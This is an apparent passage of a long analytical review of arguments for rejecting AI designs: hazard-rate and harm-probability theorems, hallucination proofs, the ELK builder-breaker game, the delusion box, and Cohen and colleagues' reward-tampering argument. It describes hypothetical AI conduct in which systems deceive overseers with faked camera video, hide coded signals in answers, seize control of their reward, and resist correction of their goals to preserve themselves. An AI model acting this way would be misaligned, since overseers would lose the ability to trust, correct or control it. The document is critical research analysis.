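Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) replaced the constant failure rate with a more flexible formula. It gives the chance of success as 2^(−(t/h)^k), where t is the task's length, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k sets how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The best-fitting k is about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, changing k from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted success on four-hour tasks from 6 to 20 per cent, but cuts the 99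 per cent horizon from 52 seconds to 3. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the flexible formula and gives a 99 per cent horizon about twenty times as long as that formula does. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain", though they are the ones that matter for much useful work.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling failure rate in METR's curves can't establish that agents repair their mistakes, because some tasks are harder per minute than others. As another illustration, suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and half have one of four hours, with a constant failure rate within each task. The agent succeeds on 45 per cent of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would predict 0.45², or 20 per cent, on two-hour tasks. The agent manages 36 per cent because nearly all its successes are on the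 easier kind, so the failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task.

Running each task twice can show whether a model's failure rate stays constant, falls or rises during a task. Suppose a model succeeds in 36 per cent of two-hour runs. If its failure rate is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk, so both will succeed 36 per cent of the time. If the rate falls during a task, both will succeed less often than that, and if it rises, more often. Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks, and found no sign of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older release, the results were evidence against a constant or falling rate. In the newer release, the results for these models depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

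The test requires that separate runs be independent, that the mix of difficulty be the same at every length, and that a long task behave like a short one that continues. These conditions are hard to meet. Zhao also reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics in this single-author preprint, although Zhao checked the proofs. It therefore remains unclear whether agents recover from their mistakes. LeCun's stronger claim doesn't depend on the answer, because horizons have grown severalfold regardless of how the rate changes within a task.

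### Probabilities above zero

Another argument starts from how a language model calculates probabilities. The usual formula gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so every possible text, including every harmful one, also has a probability above zero. But that probability may be extremely small. For example, a text of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, has a probability of 10^−120.

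Wolf and colleagues (2023) proved an early result of this kind in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Under certain assumptions about how a model combines good and bad behaviour, any bad behaviour with a probability above zero becomes likely for some input. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary users would ever come across such an input, but it is a reason to worry about hostile users who search for one.

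*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) proves that if a model can produce harmful outputs, it still can after any safety training that changes the probabilities of outputs but never sets one to zero. Such training in effect multiplies each output's probability by a positive number, so the total probability of harmful outputs stays above zero.

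The theorem puts no limit on how small the total probability of harmful outputs can be. If that total starts at 0.01 and training multiplies the probability of each harmful output by 10^−12, the new total is 10^−14. A service that gives a billion answers a day would then produce a harmful one about every 270 years. A service with the same traffic and a total of one in a million would produce a thousand a day. The theorem applies equally to both, so a company choosing between them would need to measure how often each produces harmful outputs.

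The theorem's condition also fails for many systems. Some choose only among the few most probable tokens, which gives all the others a probability of exactly zero. The theorem then no longer shows that harm is possible, though a harmful token may still be among those few.

Dutt and colleagues then add a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times per request. They state that for any such limit, there is a harm rate above zero that no filter can get below. As stated, this is false, because a filter that gives every request the same harmless refusal needs no queries and never releases anything harmful. That filter is useless, so a correct version of the claim would have to require that useful answers get through.

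The supporting theorems don't close this gap. One constructs models for which no efficient filter comes close to an ideal filter that removes only harmful outputs. But a filter can also fall short of that ideal by removing harmless outputs, which harms nobody. Another gives a minimum harm rate proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of the harmful outputs and m is the number of queries. For a fixed d, that minimum approaches zero as the number of queries grows.

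The experiments are more informative because they measure rates. Dutt and colleagues wrapped several language models in filters and gave them adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke harmful answers. The simplest filter drew several answers and released the one that looked least risky. The table shows the share of released answers that counted as harmful.

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
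|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The table doesn't establish Dutt and colleagues' conclusion that the harm rate levels off above zero, because every rate was still falling at 64 queries and there are too few points to show where they would level off. A keyword rule also decided which answers were harmful, without human judges, so Dutt and colleagues don't treat the rates as definitive lower bounds. If the labels are roughly right, though, 9 per cent is far too high for a system that hostile users can reach. That would be a good reason, based on measurement rather than the theorems, to reject this combination of model and filter.

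### Invented answers

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that no model can avoid it. They use a diagonal argument, the technique behind Turing's result on halting. They list all the language models in some class as M1, M2, M3 and so on, and all possible questions as q1, q2, q3 and so on. They then define the correct answer to q1 as something other than M1's answer, the correct answer to q2 as something other than M1's or M2's answer, and so on. Each model Mn is therefore wrong about every question from qn onwards, which is infinitely many questions.

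The proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models. Nothing suggests that the truth about chemistry or people's birthdays follows such a pattern. The proof therefore shows that no model is right under every possible definition of the correct answers, but not how well a given model answers the questions people ask.

A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never give a wrong answer. Suppose that q1 comes up half the time, q2 a quarter, q3 an eighth, and so on. A model that answers only the first 30 questions correctly is then wrong less than once in a billion times, because the later questions together come up that rarely.

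Suzuki and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proving that enough training data of sufficient quality can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, even though infinitely many inputs still produce one. Their result is compatible with that of Xu and colleagues, who count inputs, whereas Suzuki and colleagues weight them by how often they occur. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can collect enough data.

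In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) try to explain why hallucinations are common. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from examples. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost three points, a guess would raise the expected score only if its chance of being right were above 75 per cent, since at 75 per cent the expected gain is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

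On this account, hallucination is frequent but avoidable. A model that answered from a checked list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but Xu and colleagues would count its "I don't know" as a hallucination because they count any departure from the correct answer. The right definition depends on the safety property required. If a hospital needs a system that never invents a drug dose, declining to answer is acceptable, and the diagonal argument is no reason to reject the system.

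### Safe settings with no volume

Another argument for rejecting the whole class is that safe models are extremely rare. Training sets a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. A network with two parameters corresponds to a point on a plane, and one with a million parameters to a point in a space of a million dimensions. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that the safe points have measure zero, meaning they have no volume, just as a line across a square has no area. The paper concludes that finding a safe network with a million parameters by random sampling would take around 2^1,000,000 attempts.

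But developers find parameters by training, not by drawing them at random. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and is safe only if both are 0. A random draw from the plane has zero probability of hitting that single point. Now suppose training minimises a² + b² by gradient descent, which moves the parameters in the direction that lowers this score fastest. With a step size of 1/2, a becomes a − ½ × 2a = 0, and b becomes 0 in the same way, so training reaches the only safe point in one step, wherever it starts. Conversely, safe points could fill 99 per cent of a square while training led to the unsafe 1 per cent.

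Yao also proves that a typical training path never meets such a thin set. But the proof takes as an axiom that a "generic" path avoids thin sets, and a path steered towards safety isn't generic in this sense. The axiom therefore rules out by assumption what developers are trying to achieve. The power-seeking theorems left a similar gap, because counting reward functions doesn't show which ones training will produce.

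Yao's proof that safe networks have measure zero also contains an error. Yao gives each network a safety margin that changes continuously with the parameters, and calls a network safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao then claims that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network's margin below ε. This can be true if the margin is exactly ε, but if the margin is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, continuity implies that all sufficiently small changes leave the network safe. The safe networks around it then fill a small region with nonzero volume, and so nonzero measure. Yao wrote that a check of the core theorems in the proof assistant Lean was in progress, but Lean would not accept this step.

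A simulation in the same preprint also fits badly with the claim. Yao drew 50,000 simple linear policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 0.01. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but at that rate a random search would find a safe policy after about 270 attempts on average.

Yao also uses a counting argument to show that safe policies are very rare. There are 65,536 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of four yes-or-no inputs, and only one of them may be safe. But a rare policy isn't necessarily hard to write. Only one of the 65,536 correctly reports whether all four inputs are "yes", and any programmer can write it in a line of code.

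*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), a second preprint, applies the argument to functions instead of parameters. A universal approximator is a type of network that, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Yao claims that almost all smooth functions are full of points where a tiny change in input causes a catastrophic change in output, and that useful networks must therefore have such points too. But "almost all" depends on how functions are sampled, and the space of smooth functions has no standard equivalent of volume. A network that can represent a dangerous function also won't necessarily do so.

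Yao applies the argument to a common type of network made of ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Yao treats the boundaries where units switch on as the places where catastrophes happen, but the output doesn't jump there. A unit outputs 0 for an input of −0.01 and 0.01 for an input of 0.01. In one example, Yao calculates that a safe network could have a complexity, meaning the number of units or parameters, of at most about 0.00003. This limit would rule out every network, including one that gives the same harmless answer to everything.

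Yao concedes that training favours stable regions and that a random input is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This leaves the claim that unusual or hostile inputs can still make a trained network fail. There is good evidence for it, because researchers have repeatedly made networks err with changes to inputs too small for people to notice. An analyst can find out how easily a particular network fails by repeating such experiments on it, but can't tell this from the volume of safe parameters.

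## Rejections that rest on informal arguments

Analysts also reject designs without proving anything. They describe how a design could go wrong, check that the description is consistent with what they know, and advise against the design. Such arguments can cover systems that nobody knows how to describe mathematically, but good arguments are harder to tell from bad ones when there is no proof to check.

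### One believable failure

Christiano (2021) made this into a procedure in *My research methodology*. He proposes an algorithm for training an AI, then tries to tell a concrete story in which the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. If the story contradicts nothing he knows about the world, he changes the algorithm or looks for another. He doesn't have to show that the failure is likely, or count the possible failures, which is a step in some arguments about scheming AI.

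His first example is an AI that learns from human feedback in three steps:

1. One model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any sequence of the AI's actions.
2. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict their ratings.
3. The AI searches for a plan whose predicted video will get a high rating.

In Christiano's story, the first model comes to understand the world better than the people who rate the videos. Some plans then gain influence in ways the model can predict but people can't see. The AI could use that influence to take over the cameras and show a convincing fiction. A fiction can look much better than anything that could happen, so the search picks a plan that produces one.

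The search matters because it can find very rare plans. Suppose one plan in a million stages a perfect video, and no honest plan looks as good. An AI that examines a thousand random plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such a plan, but one that examines ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it.

Christiano also describes a scenario in which training assistants to point out consequences that people had missed could fail. The AI's model might track things that no camera shows, such as the code running on a computer, in ways too complex for any assistant to break into explainable pieces. People could then ignore the model and lose its useful predictions, or trust it and risk choosing a plan that deceives them.

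Christiano tests a story about how a design could fail by adding detail. For example, the AI might change some configuration files in a way that creates a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. Sometimes the detail shows that the story is impossible. He considered a scheme that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict the videos. In his story against it, the best model describes only atoms and reads the video off a simulated computer. People could then predict the video without learning whether anyone had hacked the cameras. But a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself, so the story failed. He then repaired it by replacing the model of atoms with one that uses other unfamiliar concepts, which would cause the same trouble.

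He thought the failure with human feedback was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain. He also rejects an algorithm if a story shows that it would be uncompetitive, for instance because it needs far more computation than an ordinary system. Some of the algorithms he rejects might therefore be safe but uncompetitive.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turned the procedure into a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train an AI, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. The builder can then argue that the situation is impossible or propose a different method.

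In the main example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera in the vault will show, and the AI chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions might let a robber take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The builder therefore wants to train a "reporter", an addition to the predictor's network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

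The builder first proposes training the reporter on questions about situations so simple that people know the answers. The breaker points out that two kinds of reporter would answer all of these questions correctly. A "direct translator" puts the information in the predictor into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which never happens in training, so the training could produce either.

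To make the example concrete, the breaker assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues accept that real neural networks are messier, but argue that a method meant to work whatever a network learns must also work in this simple case. The table gives some of the later rounds.

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
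|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and supplies the true answers | The reporter simulates a more careful person, who would catch human tricks but not the AI's |
| AI assistants teach people what the predictor knows | Teaching it may take far more computation than the predictor needed to learn it |
| Penalise complicated reporters | If the predictor is large enough, translating its knowledge is more complicated than simulating a person |
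| Penalise slow reporters | Translating a huge predictor's knowledge may also be slower than simulating a person |
| Penalise reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's calculation | If a robber tampers with the camera before the theft, the reporter can tell what people will believe before it can tell what will happen |
| Penalise answers that don't fit together across situations | The reporter works out which answers will look consistent to people |

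These counterexamples vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues called their argument against the consistency check "very far from watertight". They also couldn't rule out a clever set of training questions that would make simulating a person slower than translating. The counterexample about teaching depends on their requirement that a solution use only slightly more computation than training the AI without it. A developer who could supply the extra computation would have no reason to reject the assistants on that ground.

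The breaker must also describe a case where the reporter's answer is clearly wrong about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and where the AI understands the question and knows the right answer. Both players may leave details vague if they could supply them on request, much as mathematicians leave routine steps out of a proof. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can specify a whole world as completely as a mathematician can specify a graph. Christiano concedes that this difference gives traditional theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case.

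### What the prize contest produced

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to play the builder. Its rules, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, listed nine features that a counterexample could use. For example, the predictor might be vastly larger than any human model of the world, and some tampering might be unlike any that people could detect. A proposal earned $5,000 if it survived all nine, even if the Center could break it with a new feature. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal the Center hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

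The first round of the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest brought 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The Center's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals in all and awarded $274,000, through 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The Center described the main families of proposals, which covered about 90 per cent of the entries, and gave counterexamples to them. Most entries explored approaches that it had already considered.

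One winning idea used a robber who puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The screen goes up in one second on the first attempt, and each later attempt halves that time, until the screen goes up between two frames and nobody watching can notice. Between the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, a human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe", while a direct translator's answers stay almost the same. The builder could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state barely changes. The Center's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes such a sentence very little but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

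Another family of proposals rewarded the reporter for giving answers that help a second AI with some task. The simplest versions failed because the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Better versions prevented such codes, but the reporter could still send signals through answers that nobody can check, for example about the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center called this possibility a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption" and awarded prizes to the proposals it could reject only by making such an assumption.

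The contest therefore improved the designs as well as defeating them, since the breaker had to assume more to defeat the better ones. If a story needs four independent features, each with an even chance of being real (again, illustrative numbers), the chance that all four are real is one in sixteen, though the design might also fail when some of them are not. The contest wasn't an independent test of the counterexamples, because the Center both produced them and judged the entries. The Center acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls".

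### Objections and replies

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the power-seeking theorems, asked Christiano how he decides that a story is good enough to make him abandon an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows otherwise, "so I have a pretty low bar". A low bar suits his aim of finding an algorithm that works whatever neural networks turn out to learn, but it is much less suitable for a company choosing between products, because a story that meets it could still be extremely unlikely.

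Others object that his stories involve unrealistically simple AI systems, such as one that deduces everything from a list of axioms. He answers that a method that fails with simple reasoning will probably fail with complex reasoning too, and that he knows of no method that works because of complexity. This is a good defense of searching for general methods, but a weaker reason to reject a design that relies on a measured fact about real networks, since he set out to find methods that don't need such facts.

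Shah also worried that one general story could be used to reject any design. Designers never fully control what a model learns or how it will behave in new circumstances. An analyst can therefore always say that the model learned a rule that works except in some circumstance the designers overlooked, and that this circumstance then arose. Christiano replied that an analyst must explain how the harm happens, including what the rule is and why it would lead the model to kill people. But he can't specify a billion parameters one by one, so he has to judge when the story is detailed enough. Shah accepted this but said he couldn't reproduce Christiano's judgement himself.

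A serious weakness of reaching verdicts by informal argument is that two competent analysts can disagree and have no proof to settle the matter. Requiring the argument to give a mechanism does help, because it helps exclude arguments that fit every algorithm equally well and so give no reason to prefer one to another.

Christiano sometimes rescues an algorithm by adding an assumption about the world that rules out the story of how it fails. A commenter on *My research methodology* thought that researchers are far too reluctant to do this. People who develop learning algorithms usually assume nothing about the function their program must learn. For an agent, that function describes its surroundings, so by this convention they can't even assume that a competent body is overseeing it. The commenter had designed an agent with three safety interlocks. It could still fail through a bizarre prediction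 error, in which it expected that removing the interlocks would leave them untouched and also raise production. The commenter was willing to assume that such an error is very unlikely, and to test the assumption in simulations and experiments.

That seems reasonable when somebody can do the testing. The argument for reluctance is that assuming a risk away doesn't remove it. If the design needs competent overseers and the company has none, the scenario that the assumption ruled out can still happen.

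Each counterexample defeats one design or family of designs, so defeating one proposal after another doesn't show that none can work. An impossibility result would have to cover every design, including those nobody has thought of. Christiano and colleagues didn't claim such a result. They saw little reason to think they were stuck, and Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 per cent. They would also have counted it as progress to find a single situation that defeated every algorithm they could think of.

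The same gap affects a design that survives, because people may not have thought of the right failure story yet. Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety, only good arguments and "years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story", followed by a great deal of practical work. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked Christiano why the record of cryptography didn't make him more pessimistic. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and that developers mostly don't treat them as a priority. But he allowed that reviewing cases where experts' analyses had failed subtly might change his mind.

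### From stories to estimates

The Alignment Research Center now works on a different question, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal view by one of its researchers. The Center hopes to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically by analysing the model's internal workings, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Ordinary testing can't estimate the rate of rare failures. If a model fails on one input in ten million, 100,000 random tests have a 99 per cent chance of finding no failures.

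The Center wants "mechanistic" estimates, which are made without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. The researcher gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 52 per cent. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumptions that half of all the numbers do and that one number provides no information about another. The 20 cases above the expected 500 then raise the estimate by only about 20 in a billion.

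Such an estimate can be badly wrong if its starting assumptions are wrong. The Center hopes that when this happens, there will be a structural reason that researchers can find and add to the calculation. It also conjectures that, for any type of network, some mechanistic method does at least as well as random sampling, averaged over networks with random parameters. It has a method that beats sampling for one simple type of network.

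Trained networks are not random, however, and somebody could in principle scramble a network's parameters so that inspecting them revealed nothing. The Center therefore plans to watch the training and record each structure as it forms. The researcher admits that the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. Work on detecting good results that come about for the wrong reasons, such as a video that looks reassuring even though the diamond has been stolen, is "mostly on the back burner", because nobody has stated the idea as a precise conjecture. If the programme succeeded, it would give a company the probability of a failure, which a story about that failure doesn't include.

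### Precise and imprecise theories

An informal argument also becomes less reliable as it gets longer. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build on it through two or more levels of abstraction, and imprecise if it supports at most one. Their example of a precise theory is an economics that could build a theory of markets on personal preferences, and then a theory of inflation and recessions on the theory of markets. An imprecise theory is more like an analogy, which can give useful predictions about closely related cases but can't support further theories.

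Every abstraction leaves something out, and anyone who uses it assumes that the missing details don't matter. Anyone who builds a second conclusion on the first has to assume this again. For example, "an agent with a goal usually does better if it stays switched on" follows in one step from a simple theory of agents. To conclude that the office assistant will lock the door, an analyst must also assume that training gave it a lasting goal, that it understands the button, and that it plans far enough ahead. Rice and Manheim report Shah's view that the theories from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute will always be too imprecise to support conclusions more than one level up.

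Christiano's story about the cameras has four main steps. The model must understand more than the people do, some plans must gain influence that people can't see, that influence must be enough to control the cameras, and the false picture the cameras show must look better than reality. If, for illustration, each step has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. Any chance above zero is enough to show that the design could fail, but 41 per cent is too low to show that it probably will, unless there are other routes to failure.

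Adding detail to a story makes it easier to check for contradictions but makes that exact sequence of events less likely. A vivid account of configuration files and emails can be more convincing than a vague one even though it is less probable.

### How formalising can change the verdict

Writing an argument in mathematics can expose a choice that the informal version left open. In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring considered agents that can rewrite their own code, and imagined offering the highest possible reward to any agent that turns itself into a trivially simple program. An agent that cares only about reward has every reason to accept. But it is equally natural to argue that the agent would refuse, because a future self with a different goal would neglect the present one.

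Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that the verdict depends on which of three value functions the agent uses to calculate the worth of a future. Suppose the office assistant scores one point for each invoice it files, and would file 10 today. It could instead rewrite its goal so that doing nothing scores 100, and it would then file none.

| Value function | How the assistant evaluates the rewrite | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it |
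|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Foresees the change and uses whatever goal it will have by then | 10 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Uses its present goal but doesn't foresee that its behaviour will change | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | Foresees the change and uses its present goal | 10 | 0 |

The hedonistic assistant rewrites its goal, much like an agent that seizes control of its own reward. The ignorant assistant is indifferent to changes in its goal, so it might rewrite it by accident or for a tiny side benefit. The realistic assistant keeps its goal. An analyst who rejected all three because "agents that can modify themselves will corrupt their goals" would be wrong about the realistic assistant.

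The realistic assistant could still fail a different safety requirement. If the company had given it the wrong goal and wanted to replace that goal, the assistant would judge the new goal by its current one. A new goal that led it to file no invoices would again be worth 0, so the assistant would have a reason to resist the correction.

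## Whether the agent in the theory resembles the agent that is built

A theorist can be right about the agent in a formal model but wrong about the system a company builds. One claim with a long enough history to follow from theory to experiment is that an AI trained by reward would, if capable enough, seize control of the reward signal. If this is true of the agents people build, it is a reason to reject a very common way of training them.

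### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined an agent that can edit what it sees. Its environment consists of an ordinary world and a "delusion box" that sits between that world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent acts in the world and writes a program for the box. The box initially passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show something else. The box stands for any shortcut that lets an agent alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

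Ring and Orseau considered four versions of AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computation. The agents differ in what they maximise and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward it receives | Yes, to give itself the highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeker | Its chance of soon observing that a goal has been met | Yes, to show itself those observations |
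| Predictor | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | What it learns about its surroundings | Not consistently, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself |

In the argument about the reinforcement learner, P is the probability the learner assigns to the box existing, and r is the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. The highest possible reward is 1. Using the box is then worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes that honest work earns the full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better whenever P is above 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the learner uses the box once it is about 67 per cent sure that the box exists.

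The goal-seeker uses the box at much lower values of P. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. Suppose, for illustration, that it could show itself the right observations in three steps but would need ten to reach the goal honestly. It would then use the box if P were above 2^(3 − 10), which is less than 1 per cent.

The arguments about the other two agents are looser. Once the predictor thinks the box probably exists, it uses the box to block out the real world, because the real world might surprise it. Ring and Orseau's argument about the knowledge-seeker applies to a version that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. In a footnote, they also assume that the learning agent has already explored enough to be as confident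 as necessary that the box exists. The calculation therefore shows what the agent would do after finding the box, but not whether it would find it.

An agent that gives itself perfect rewards doesn't necessarily threaten anybody. The threat arises when Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their special case, the reinforcement learner can only stay as it is or turn into a "simpleton" that always sets the box to output zero. The intact agent can always get a reward of 1 and the simpleton always gets 0, so an optimal reinforcement learner keeps its code intact and behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

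Ring and Orseau thought this would hold for real reinforcement learners "under reasonable circumstances", but they argued for it only in the special case. A reinforcement learner can use the box to change its reward and still see everything else. They were less sure about the goal-seeker and the predictor, which have to replace what they see and so can't watch for danger while they use the box. Such an agent might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

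Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. But an agent designed only to gain knowledge might behave as intended and still run harmful experiments on people. Someone who needed a harmless system could therefore accept their argument and still reject the knowledge-seeking agent.

A designer can also change what the agent's goal refers to. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed defining an agent's utility by its model of the world instead of its observations. If such an agent wants a clean room, showing itself a picture of a clean room doesn't help, because its model still contains the dirty room. The agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard pointed out that an inaccurate one causes much simpler failures anyway. For example, a person who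 mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

### An agent that has to find the shortcut

In their 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to fill the gap left by Ring and Orseau's footnote. They argued that a capable agent would discover the shortcut for itself.

Cohen explained their main example in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and gives it to an AI as its reward. The AI has to learn how its actions affect the number and then choose actions that raise it.

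The AI's reward might depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. These numbers have always been equal, so the AI's past observations fit both explanations. The AI could test them by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, the camera explanation is right. The reward will rise, because the computer has only ever received what the camera sees.

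The argument from this example to disaster needs six assumptions, which Cohen assessed in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022). In outline, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for how its surroundings work. It will therefore think of the camera explanation.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts accordingly. It will therefore consider an experiment.
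3. It has no strong bias against the camera explanation. The experiment therefore seems to have a reasonable chance of paying off.
4. The experiment is cheap whichever explanation is right.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. The agent can therefore probably find a way to take lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible. People therefore probably can't stop it.

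The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to tamper once, and the last two make the tampering permanent. An agent that plans far ahead would also protect its reward against even unlikely interference. It could always make the reward slightly safer by using more energy and equipment, which people also need. In an article for The Decoder, the three researchers wrote that deploying such an agent would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

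Whether the agent experiments depends heavily on how far ahead it plans. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns a reward of 0.7 per step and that the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of 0.1. The experiment takes one step. If the camera explanation is right, the agent earns 1 on that step and every later one. Otherwise it earns nothing on that step and 0.7 on each later one. Over N steps, the expected reward is 0.1N + 0.9 × 0.7(N − 1) for experimenting and 0.7N for honest work, so experimenting is better only if N is above 21. An agent that planned only ten steps ahead would keep working, which is why Cohen regards short-sighted agents as one possible way to avoid the problem.

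Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" to mean capable enough to take over the world if it tried. He doesn't expect an AI that is only as capable as people to be an existential danger, except by helping to create a more advanced one. No firm prediction about today's models therefore follows from his argument.

Cohen stressed that the paper had passed peer review. Reviewers can check whether its conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not whether future systems will satisfy them. In his essay, Cohen deals with this by assigning probabilities. He put the chance that general AI eventually causes an existential catastrophe, if it arrives by 2070, at 39 per cent or more. He based this figure on his own judgements, not on experiments, and deliberately biased them towards optimism. One of these estimates was a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent from unconcerned developers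 would violate at least one of the six assumptions.

The magic-box example also assumes that the agent can learn its goal only from a number. When the interviewer asked why people couldn't just tell the AI to improve the world, Cohen answered that nobody had a clear way to turn a written instruction into a program that acts on it. Language models now follow many written instructions, so this part of the example describes them less well, though following an instruction doesn't show that a model has the same goal as the person who wrote it.

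### What reward does in training

Turner, whose power-seeking theorems have a similar problem with transfer, rejected the idea that training by reward produces an agent that wants reward. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes an AI by strengthening whatever led to the reward. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. The robot needn't have thought about reward to do this, so training may not strengthen thoughts about reward.

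Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A robot that earns a lot of reward by tidying isn't necessarily a reward optimizer, because tidying and reward have always gone together. Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which make an action more likely after it has led to high reward, without using a model of the world to plan.

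The difference from AIXI is clearest for actions that the AI never tries. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for tidying and would get 100 for pressing its reward button, and that it has a one in a million chance of pressing the button in each of 10,000 training trials. There is a 99 per cent chance that it never presses the button during training, in which case the reward of 100 has no effect on it. AIXI could infer from its model of the world that pressing the button gives more reward, and press it without having done so before.

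Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner objected that, under their conditions, a person would also become a drug addict. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, a person who learned this way would eventually go there to take it. The guarantee requires the learner to take full account of rewards it has never experienced. A robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so designers don't train robots that way.

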